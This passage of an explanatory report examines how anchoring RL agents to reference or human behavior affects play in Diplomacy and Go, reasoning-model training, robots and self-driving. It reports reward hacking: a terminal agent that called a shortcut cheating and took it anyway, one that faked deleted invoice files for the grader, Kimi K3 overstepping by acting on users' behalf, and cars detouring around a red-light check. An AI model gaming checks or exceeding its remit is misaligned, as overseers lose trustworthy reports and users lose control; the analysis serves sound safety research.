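Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot, but small enough to show that both versions of Diplodocus and BRBot did better than DORA. BRBot's result suggests that training with human-like partners accounts for much of the advantage over DORA, even when the agent itself isn't anchored to human behavior.

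Starting from human play didn't have the same effect. In a separate test against a mix of AI agents, DORA scored 13%, an agent that began with human games and then trained freely scored 15%, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The agent that began with human games got steadily worse at predicting human moves as it trained, whereas Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted them accurately. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the developers of an earlier agent, DipNet, had a similar problem. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes training DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then through self-play, which made it stronger in games with self-play agents but weaker in games with agents that imitated people.

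Cicero, an agent that Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in English. Meta AI (2022) explains that Cicero first predicts what each player will do, then uses piKL to look for better policies that stay close to those predictions. It writes messages to other players in support of its plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

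### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a program that played an exact equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent. But self-play training only approximates an equilibrium, and the remaining weaknesses can be large. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns through self-play.

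The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the adversary won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any person. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

The adversary beat KataGo despite being a weak player that amateurs could defeat. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger, and the adversary captured the whole group. The trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

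KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was nine rounds in which an adversary found a new attack and KataGo trained against it. The other was a program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defense.

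| Defense | New adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced. It never lost to the original adversary after training on rings, and after nine rounds it usually beat all the earlier attackers. But small variations in the ring or the stones inside it could defeat KataGo again, although a person would find them no harder to handle. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, won 81% of games against the nine-round version. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512.

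Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network type did not cause the failure and consider self-play the likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself gets little practice against strategies the copies never try. The program was rewarded for winning, which is what the developer wanted, so the reward was not at fault. An imitator has similar trouble with situations missing from its human data, but here the gap was in the program's own experience.

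The same weakness appears in other games. Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2021 that an agent trained to exploit the two-player version of DORA could beat it in 90.5% of games, even though DORA beat top human players. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied self-play agents, mostly in small poker games, against an adversary that removes some of their legal actions. Choosing which actions to remove did more damage than removing them at random. In a family of simplified poker games, it did 2.2 times as much damage in a version with 50 game states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

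Training against a wider range of opponents may help. AlphaStar's training included agents whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main agents, and this made the main agents harder to exploit. But its online opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so the results don't show how it would do against people who could study it and play it repeatedly.

None of these experiments tested whether an anchor to human play would have protected KataGo. It might have, since even amateurs easily learn to defend a ring of stones. But imitation could teach that defense only if such positions come up often enough in human games. A tight anchor would also preserve mistakes that KataGo no longer makes.

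## Code and reasoning models: why the penalty was removed

The KL penalty became standard in language-model training when the reward was a model of human judgment, which a policy could exploit by moving far from its starting point. That reason seemed weaker once developers began to train on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards. A program can compute the result of a unit test, like the result of a game of Go, without a model of human judgment. Between March 2025 and June 2026, several developers weakened or dropped the penalty. Their reports give different reasons for doing so and almost no measurements of the effect.

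### The reasons developers gave

*DAPO* (2025), a report by the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes how to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without the KL penalty. The method modifies GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer for beating the group's average. The researchers removed GRPO's KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length "can diverge significantly from the initial model", and they concluded that the restriction was unnecessary.

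If good reasoning lies far from the starting model, a penalty on distance will hinder the agent, but it may also prevent something bad, so the distance alone doesn't justify removing the penalty. Whether the penalty is still needed depends on the reward, which the researchers discuss separately. They avoided learned reward models because of reward hacking, and gave 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They also had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was an integer, which a program can compare reliably. Because an agent can guess an integer but can't change the answer key, this check removes most of the danger that the penalty guarded against on this task.

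*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was trained with the penalty still in the objective, but at a strength that varied by domain. The paper reports that in some domains, including mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all "can yield improved performance". This is narrower than claiming that reasoning models need no penalty, and the paper gives neither the strengths nor the scores behind it. The same training run also covers general tasks, for which another language model scores each response against a rubric. Because that reward is a learned judgment, the original reason for the penalty still applies to those tasks.

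The Chinese company Zhipu AI gives the most direct explanation. Its developers removed the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). They used a mixture of automatic evaluation systems and judge models to mark answers in mathematics, science, code and tool use as right or wrong. A judge model can be fooled, so the argument from verifiable rewards applies to only part of this training.

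Zhipu kept a link to human behavior in chat by adding answers written by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", because models that learn only from model-written answers drift toward verbose and formulaic text. These examples may make the model write more like a person, but they don't show it which commands to run in a terminal.

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes small open models for terminal work, trained at the nonprofit research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington. Its co-authors include Lambert, whose textbook explains the penalty. The team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but produced lower reward than training without it, so they left it out. Ai2's *TMax 8B* (2026), the documentation for one of the models, lists the penalty's coefficient, β, as zero.

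There is less public evidence about Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, because its announcement (Kimi, 2026) doesn't describe the training objective. The announcement lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation, meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request. The company attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks, and advises customers who need firm boundaries to write them into the instructions. It is unknown whether a KL penalty would have prevented this behavior.

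OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose whether, or how strongly, they penalize distance from a reference model when training their current models. ByteDance's researchers complained in 2025 that the makers of leading reasoning models were concealing key training details. Most published explanations for dropping the penalty therefore come from Chinese companies and academic groups, and may not apply to the most capable models.

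### A flaw in the usual penalty

Some of the penalty's drawbacks may come from how GRPO computes it. For each sampled token, GRPO adds the estimate x − ln x − 1 to the training loss, where x is the reference's probability for the token divided by the agent's. The average of this estimate is the KL divergence. But training follows the gradient of the loss, and DeepSeek's developers found that the estimate's gradient is biased. When the agent gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does, the estimate pushes that probability back up with a weight that has no upper limit. The resulting noise accumulates, lowers the quality of the agent's output and can destabilize training.

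They fixed this by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the agent's current probability to the probability it had when it generated the sample. For samples from the current policy, the two versions give these weights, where a positive weight makes the token more likely:

```
usual estimate:       β · ( x − 1 )
corrected estimate:   β · ln x
```

If a token's probability has fallen from 10% under the reference model to 0.01%, x is 1,000. The usual estimate pushes the probability back up with a weight of 999β, while the corrected estimate uses a weight of 6.9β.

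The flaw also changes what the penalty protects against. Averaged over the agent's own samples, the usual weights follow the gradient of the opposite divergence, from the reference to the agent. An imitation loss measures this same divergence, which protects less against rare acts. Suppose a coding agent can make an ordinary fix for a reward of 0.5 or tamper with the tests for a reward of 1.0, and the reference tampers once in a thousand attempts. At β = 0.1, tampering could rise to 13% of attempts under the textbook KL penalty and to 80% under the usual GRPO version.

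A study that compares GRPO with and without its penalty may therefore be testing a less stable and less protective anchor than the formula suggests. DeepSeek is the only one of these developers to describe a correction, and the only one that kept the penalty.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Developers who dropped the penalty still needed to keep training stable. Large systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to update the model. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the responses often come from a slightly older version of the model. If these differences grow too large, training can collapse, with the reward falling sharply after hundreds of steps of improvement.

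Zhipu responded with a technique called IcePop, which compares the probabilities that the two programs give each token and ignores the token during training if one probability is more than twice the other. According to *GLM-5*, the original IcePop included a KL penalty, which Zhipu removed. The remaining check compares two copies of the same model, so it does not limit how far that model can move over the course of training.

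Most developers also limit how much each update can change the model. In PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, training stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% in one update, while one at 90% is effectively free to rise. ByteDance's researchers considered this too strict for the rare tokens that a model uses to explore new reasoning, so the recipe that removed the anchor also raised the upper limit to 1.28.

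Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object to limiting the ratio at all. When a token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the ratio is 100, far outside the allowed range, although almost no probability has moved. A drop from 99% to 80% changes the policy much more, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the range. Their method, DPPO, instead measures how much probability has moved. In its simplest form, it stops pushing a token's probability away from its old value once the difference exceeds a threshold, which Ivison and colleagues set at 0.1.

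To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so with a stable method it should eventually solve them all. Training collapsed without a trust region, even at a very low learning rate. It also collapsed when the method measured drift from recomputed probabilities instead of those the generating program had used. DPPO came close to a perfect score. The researchers traced the collapses to at most 0.5% of updates, which lowered the probability of a token in a wrong answer by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only those updates was enough to keep training stable.

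For rare actions, however, DPPO is looser than the PPO rule it replaces. PPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The quantilizer's guarantee relies on the same kind of limit, although PPO applies it to one update at a time. DPPO limits total variation, which is how much probability moves, and this does little to keep rare actions rare. With an upper ratio of 1.28, a one-in-a-million token would need about 47 updates to reach a probability of 10%. A DPPO threshold of 0.1 would allow that in one update, though low learning rates make such a jump unlikely. Qi and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because a model learned faster when they lifted the limits on tokens with a probability below 10%. Those tokens often mark the points where a model changes its line of reasoning, and a decision to cheat could also begin at such a point.

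DeepSeek's models sample only from the most probable tokens during training, and the developers apply the same cutoff when they update the policy. This keeps training from reinforcing tokens that were extremely improbable when the model wrote them. It offers some of the protection of a reference model that gives certain actions zero probability. But the cutoff depends on the current policy, so a token excluded at first can be included later if training makes it more probable. A harmful plan can also consist entirely of probable tokens.

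These methods address training collapse, which developers can see because the reward falls, and they then stop the run. Over-optimization is harder to notice because the reward keeps rising, as it would in a successful run, and limiting the size of each update does not reveal the problem.

### Distillation from earlier checkpoints

Training a model on one skill after another can erode the earlier skills, which a penalty toward a fixed reference would help preserve. Zhipu trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general conversation, and its developers found that such a sequence can wear down what the model learned before. They added a final stage to recover it. The model answers prompts from the earlier stages, and the checkpoints saved at the end of those stages act as teachers. Each token that the model writes receives a score of

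```
ln( π_teacher(token) / π(token) )
```

This score, averaged over the model's own tokens, is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. Zhipu removed the KL divergence from reasoning training, but it is the entire objective of the last stage, with a different reference. The teachers are earlier versions of the model, most of them already shaped by reward, so the last stage also preserves any bad behavior they had learned.

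Other developers use related methods. DeepSeek uses large amounts of reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic coding. The specialists then generate training data for the final model. After training on this data, the final model is only slightly weaker than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closes the gap. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on that model's release, describes training nine expert models with reinforcement learning for different domains and levels of effort, then distilling from several teachers at once.

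Distillation lets a developer train each specialist as hard as its domain allows, without worrying about what it forgets elsewhere. This is also how a company can drop the penalty and still release a model that holds a normal conversation. But distillation protects only the skills for which the developer has a teacher and prompts, and developers don't build teachers for behavior like leaving a customer's backups alone.

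### What the comparisons show

The table sets the reports beside two earlier experiments that measured the effect of a penalty.

| Source | Comparison | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | None that isolates the penalty | Not measured |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Different strengths in different domains | Weak or no penalty can do better in mathematics; no scores given |
| *GLM-5* | None published | Slower improvement, according to the developers |
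| Ivison and colleagues | Small penalty or none, terminal tasks | Less severe collapse, lower reward; no scores given |
| Yue and colleagues | β = 0.001 or none, verifiable rewards | Similar score with one attempt, much lower with 128 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | KL penalty or none, learned reward | True reward 16.8 with the penalty and 9.2 without |

ByteDance's researchers measured the effect of five other changes, which together raised the score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 50%, but they did not report the effect of removing the penalty. Their final model also beat DeepSeek's result on the same base model, 50% to 47%, in half as many training steps, but too many things differed for the comparison to isolate the penalty's effect.

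The claim that training improves faster without a penalty is plausible, since three groups who train models report some version of it and the theory predicts it. The downsides of removing the penalty are less certain. Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 steps. The problem was worse in tasks with more than ten turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five. They attribute it to several causes, including small numerical differences between the two programs. A penalty toward the starting model helped, but so did DPPO and larger groups of samples, which reduced reward less.

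They also evaluated each run every 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint, which for the 8-billion-parameter model came at step 300 of 500. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, so choosing a checkpoint this way may replace part of what the penalty did, though how well it works is limited by the quality of the test used to choose.

Only Laidlaw and colleagues compared the proxy reward with a separate measure of the true reward, and their proxy was a learned reward. None of the comparisons that used verifiable rewards reports whether the penalty reduced cheating, although that was its original purpose.

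### Does training stay close without a penalty?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a reason to worry less about the missing penalty. The paper compared reinforcement learning with training on fixed examples, in both language models and robot models. At similar performance on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from their starting point in KL divergence and had forgotten less of what they could do before. The paper argues that this happens because reinforcement learning reinforces the model's own attempts, so it favors solutions that the model already uses over others that would also work.

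In an idealized case, training without a penalty would still make no action more than 1/p times as common, where p is the probability that the starting model passes a check. Of all the policies that always pass, the closest to the starting model keeps only that model's passing attempts, in their original proportions. This policy is a quantilizer with q = p, so the limit would hold if training stopped exactly there.

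The guarantee weakens as tasks get harder. In the next table, the starting model passes by tampering in 0.1% of its attempts at every task, but its rate of honest solutions varies from task to task.

| Honest solutions by the starting model | Tampering after training | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.5% | 17% | 5.1 |
| 0.05% | 67% | 6.5 |

Developers train on hard tasks because a model has little to learn from easy ones. Zhipu selected mathematics and science problems that its previous model solved rarely or never. In the training runs by Ivison and colleagues, all 32 attempts failed on about 40% of the sampled tasks. When every attempt at a task fails, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. But if one attempt passes by cheating, it is the only success, and the whole update pushes the model toward that attempt.

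Real training also won't necessarily keep the passing attempts in their original proportions. A reward with a length penalty, such as DeepSeek's, favors shorter passing answers, and tampering with a test may take fewer steps than repairing a program.

ByteDance's researchers justified dropping the penalty by observing that reasoning models move far from their starting point. This seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, but both can be right. The Qwen Pilot Team found that training without a penalty can leave most token choices almost unchanged, yet small differences add up over long answers, and ByteDance allowed up to 20,480 tokens.

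### Can an agent cheat a verifiable reward?

Coding agents work inside the environment that holds the files and programs they are graded on. Each terminal task in *TMAX* comes with a set of files, an instruction and a program that verifies the result, which a language model usually wrote. After releasing a first set of 14,601 tasks, Ivison and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, review all of them.

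| Verdict | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| An agent could pass without fully completing the task | 76.4% |
| The files already contained the answer or the tests | 10.9% |
| The instruction contradicted the check or the environment | 4.2% |
| Other problems | 0.8% |
| No problem found | 7.7% |

These figures probably overstate how often agents cheated, because the reviewer was a language model and a gap in a check is easier to notice than to exploit. Still, the rewards for most of these tasks were verifiable only in the sense that a program computed them. The researchers had the same model repair the faulty tasks and discarded 1,036 that it could not fix, but they did not fully review the repaired versions again.

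A small penalty reportedly lowered the reward in June 2026, when training still used the original tasks. Some of the lost reward may have reflected useful skill, and some may have been credit for work the agent had not finished. Determining how much came from each would require a second, stricter check.

Most of the improvement without a penalty seems to be real. In the June experiments, training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on a separate set of terminal tasks from 16.1% to 28.8%. Its scores also rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on a test of repairing real software and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics, though the training tasks did not closely resemble either. The model evidently learned a lot from weak checks, because honest attempts usually pass them too.

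The trained model also cheated. Ivison and colleagues made what they call a light check of its attempts at the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases. In one, the model was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but imported it directly from the program's memory. In its reasoning, the model described this as cheating and wrote "I need to fix this!", but it later decided that nothing prohibited the shortcut and submitted its solution. In the other, it accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. It reasoned that the grader probably checked only the final state of the files.

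Both attempts scored zero, so the benchmark's checks worked. With three attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 267 attempts, the rate of detected cheating would be 0.7%, though a light check may have missed other cases. The two attempts show that a model trained on outcomes alone can recognize a shortcut as cheating and still take it. The researchers didn't report a rate for the model before training, so it's unclear whether removing the penalty caused the behavior.

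*Rate or Fate?* models how a penalty would limit bad answers when checks are faulty. It tracks the log-odds of a bad answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of bad answers. The penalty pulls the log-odds back toward the reference's level at a speed of β times the gap. If a faulty check pushes the log-odds up at a constant speed g, they settle g/β above that level. With g/β = 5, bad answers that made up 0.1% of the reference's output would settle at 13%. Without the penalty (β = 0), their share keeps rising until somebody repairs the check or stops training.

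The argument from verifiable rewards therefore holds only for the narrow class of tasks where the check is accurate and the agent can't tamper with it. Math problems with integer answers meet both conditions, but tasks checked by a judge model or by unit tests the agent can edit do not.

### How much protection the penalty still gave

Many developers were already using very weak penalties before they removed them. With rewards between 0 and 1, a strategy that raises the reward from 0 to 1 is worth adopting as long as its divergence from the reference is less than 1/β, where β is the penalty coefficient. That limit is 10 and 33 nats at the β values of 0.1 and 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used. It rises to 1,000 nats at the 0.001 that Yue and colleagues tested, and to 10,000 at the 0.0001 in NVIDIA's recipe, which also reset the reference during training. These comparisons are rough because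 the scale of the rewards differs. But making an act certain when the reference would do it one time in a million takes a divergence of only 13.8 nats. Removing such a weak penalty therefore gives up little worst-case protection, because earlier reductions had already eliminated most of it.

Tasks have also grown longer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, when ByteDance published its recipe, the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Developers changed much else over that period, and none of the reports shows how much of the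 gain came from looser anchoring.

Total divergence grows with the length of the task. Kimi K3 can handle a million tokens at once, and its developers report that it designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run without human help. At an average of 0.002 nats per token, the divergence over a million tokens is 2,000 nats. At this length, only a limit on divergence over the whole episode would restore a guarantee against rare harms, and none of these reports describes one.

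To compute the penalty, a developer has to run the reference model alongside the agent throughout training, which also tracks how far the agent has moved from that model. A developer who removes the penalty can save compute by no longer running the reference model, but then loses this measurement.

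## Robots and self-driving cars

Learning without examples takes a lot of failure. A coding agent can fail a unit test thousands of times with little harm, but a robot arm that forces a memory card into its slot at the wrong angle may break the card, and a real car can't be allowed to crash repeatedly while it learns to avoid collisions. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained simulated cars with no human data. After 100 million steps, roughly a year of driving, the cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing.

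Demonstrations let a developer skip most of this stage and make success common enough for a reward to reinforce it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms on three tasks without demonstrations or human help, and the arms never succeeded at any of them. Developers of physical agents therefore have a stronger reason than most to start from human data, although an agent that only imitates people also tends to fail.

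### How small errors grow

Behavioral cloning trains a policy only on situations that the demonstrators reached. Good drivers seldom drift toward the curb, so recordings of them contain few examples of steering back. If an imitating car drifts half a meter, it enters a situation that its training data covers less well, so its next action is likely to be worse, and it drifts further. Roboticists call these compounding errors and usually cite a 2011 analysis by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell.

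Suppose a car makes a mistake with probability ε at each decision and never recovers from one. Over T decisions, as long as ε · T is small, the expected number that it spends off course is about

```
ε · T² / 2
```

If a car makes ten decisions a second, errs once in 10,000 decisions and never recovers from a mistake, it makes an average of about half a decision off course in a 10-second drive and about 50 in a 100-second drive. That is a hundredfold increase for a drive ten times as long. If the car recovered from every mistake at once, the average would grow only tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

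In the insulin-pump simulation, a flawed reward slowly pushed the agent into situations that the reference rarely reached. A robot trained only to imitate can drift into such situations even without a reward. One remedy, called DAgger, lets the robot act, has a person show the right action in the situations it reaches, and adds those examples to the training data. This teaches the robot to recover, though still only by imitation.

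### Waymo's combination of imitation and reward

Another remedy is to add a reward that penalizes bad outcomes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at the self-driving company Waymo using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their training objective combines an imitation loss with a simple safety reward that penalizes the car for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The car has to learn everything else about driving, such as which lane to use, from the demonstrations.

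Imitation and the reward complement each other. The car has many examples to imitate in common situations but few in rare ones, where the reward dominates.

To find the hard segments, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which ones would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's existing planners drove them in simulation. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments, where a failure is a collision or leaving the road. Closed-loop imitation trains a policy in simulation to drive in a way that is hard to tell from the recordings.

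| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination failed 38% less often than the best imitator. Over all segments it did no better than that imitator and covered less distance, partly because the reward did not include progress. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large loss of safety.

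Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the closed-loop imitator by cause. Fewer of the combined policy's failures involved leaving the road or clipping something, but seven involved straying into the wrong lane or merging badly, and none of the imitator's did. The reward included nothing about lanes, so loosening the anchor weakened lane-keeping behavior that the policy had learned only from human data.

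Another 15 of the combined policy's failures may be due more to the test than to the policy. The other road users replayed recorded movements and could not react, so they sometimes drove into the policy's car when it was not where the original driver had been.

### When the reference policy is too confident

An imitation loss applies only to recorded situations, while a KL penalty compares the agent with the reference in every situation the agent reaches, including those where the reference has little data to support its predictions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed that when the reference is confident in such predictions, the penalty can stop the agent from learning.

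A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as how far to turn a joint. The policy gives each one a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the reference's curve has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the divergence is

```
KL  =  ln(σ₀/σ)  +  ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²)  −  1/2
```

Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, and the agent's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 0.3 away from the reference's. The divergence also depends on the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, which is smaller when the reference is more confident. For the same agent behavior, the divergence is 1.2 nats at σ₀ = 0.3, 4.5 nats at σ₀ = 0.1, and about 497 nats at σ₀ = 0.01.

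Rudner and colleagues found that when neural networks are trained on demonstrations, their probability curves often narrow in situations unlike the training data, where a good reference's curve would widen. Training fits the curve to the recorded situations, and nothing in the objective controls its width elsewhere. In their tests the width shrank toward zero, so the penalty pulled the agent hardest toward the reference in the situations the demonstrations covered least.

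The researchers measured the effect on a simulated hand that learned to open a door from 25 demonstrations. Every version used the same reference means, which alone opened the door about 80% of the time, and only the widths differed. When neural networks estimated the widths, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time, far less often than their own reference. With widths from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The neural networks in this test already had a minimum width, so setting one was not enough to prevent the failure.

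Some of the performance that developers lose to an anchor may therefore be due to a badly built reference. But the repair loosens the anchor in unfamiliar situations so that the agent can explore them, whereas the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda becomes more cautious there. Free exploration is harmless for a simulated hand, but on a public road, unfamiliar situations are where a developer would most want some restraint.

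### Human corrections during training

Luo and colleagues trained a robot with human data but didn't require it to imitate people. For each task, they recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and trained a classifier to recognize success from camera images. The robot then practiced while a person watched, ready to take over with a 3D mouse if it got stuck or into trouble. Half the examples in each training batch came from the human data and half from the robot's own experience. The algorithm used both to learn which actions lead to success, and it included no penalty for acting differently from the person.

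Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. They included plugging parts into a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The trained robots succeeded in every test. Imitators averaged a 49.7% success rate, although for most tasks they had learned from as many demonstrations and corrections. The trained robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6, because the algorithm gives more weight to early success than to late success.

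A comparison on three tasks separates the uses of human data. The third row is the method from *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation*.

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioral cloning, 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning with an imitation loss, 200 demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
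| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Luo and colleagues' full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the two assembly tasks, keeping the robot close to the demonstrations made it perform about as poorly as a robot trained to imitate them. Using the demonstrations only as experience to learn from worked better on two of the three tasks, but the dashboard task also required corrections. In this case, the robot needed human data, but keeping it close to human behavior hurt its performance.

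A person could also stop the robot, a low-level controller limited contact forces, and each policy did a single job at a fixed workstation. These limits suit a factory better than a home or a street. The perfect scores leave some doubt about reliability, since 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied similar ideas to a general-purpose model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. Robots running the model then practiced one job at a time, such as folding laundry or making espresso, and a person sometimes stepped in to correct them. People labeled each attempt a success or failure.

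A second network learned from these labels to predict how many steps remain in the job. An action counts as good if it leads to a result sufficiently better than that prediction. The researchers trained the model on all the data, with a text label marking each action as good or bad, and then ran it with the label set to "positive".

In theory, this gives the reference policy restricted to its better actions, much like a quantilizer applied separately at each step, and it has the same weakness over long sequences. The reference policy also changes over time. Amin and colleagues describe it as a mixture of human behavior and previously deployed policies, and the share from the robot's own policies grows with every round of practice.

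In each round, they retrained the original pre-trained model on the enlarged dataset instead of continuing from the latest version, which they found helped avoid drift. They also labeled every human correction as good, whatever the second network predicted, because they assumed that experts always correct well.

With practice, the robot more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items it finished per hour and roughly halved its failure rate on both jobs. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every job except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a separate test, a robot that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way learned to fold it correctly 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, without further human examples. Changing a specific habit took little data, which helps a developer who has noticed the habit and defined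 success correctly.

### Racing and driving without demonstrations

Some physical systems have matched or beaten people without learning from human demonstrations. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, supplemented with data from the physical world. Swift raced three human champions, including the world champions of two leagues, and won several races against each.

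The crashes during training happened in a simulator. On real hardware, they would have made the training impractical. The race also required little human judgment, because the developers wanted the drone to finish first, the course was fixed, and no bystander had to predict what the drone would do next.

Driving lacks these advantages, but Apple's system, GigaFlow, also learns without human data. One network controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulated town and learns through self-play. Each agent is rewarded for reaching its destination and staying centered in its lane, and penalized for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The weights on these terms vary at random from agent to agent, so the network trains with both cautious and reckless drivers. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days and costs under $8,000,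 based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometers.

The policy set records on three driving benchmarks, two of which use recorded real-world scenes. In one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In long simulations it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash, but the figures are hard to compare because the simulated cars shared the road only with copies of themselves that were set to drive safely. The researchers caution that all of this took place in simulation and that their work largely left out interpreting camera images.

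GigaFlow relies on hand-written rewards where other systems rely on human examples, so any rule the designers leave out or describe badly is a possible loophole. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe one in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a similar system on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy it. Their simulator penalized cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, and some cars drove around the line by moving into the oncoming lane.

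The researchers watched 110 of one policy's red-light violations on a benchmark. About 16% were detours of this kind. Most of the rest arose because the benchmark and their simulator define a violation differently. The cars also ignored stop signs when the road was clear, because the reward never required them to stop.

GigaFlow had almost no red-light violations, although its reward was similar, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell. Its network was about ten times larger and trained on far more driving. A loophole in the reward therefore doesn't always lead to a hack, but a developer who relies on rewards alone has to find such loopholes by testing. A reference policy learned from human drivers would have penalized the detour from the start, because people hardly ever take it.

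### Why other road users need a predictable car

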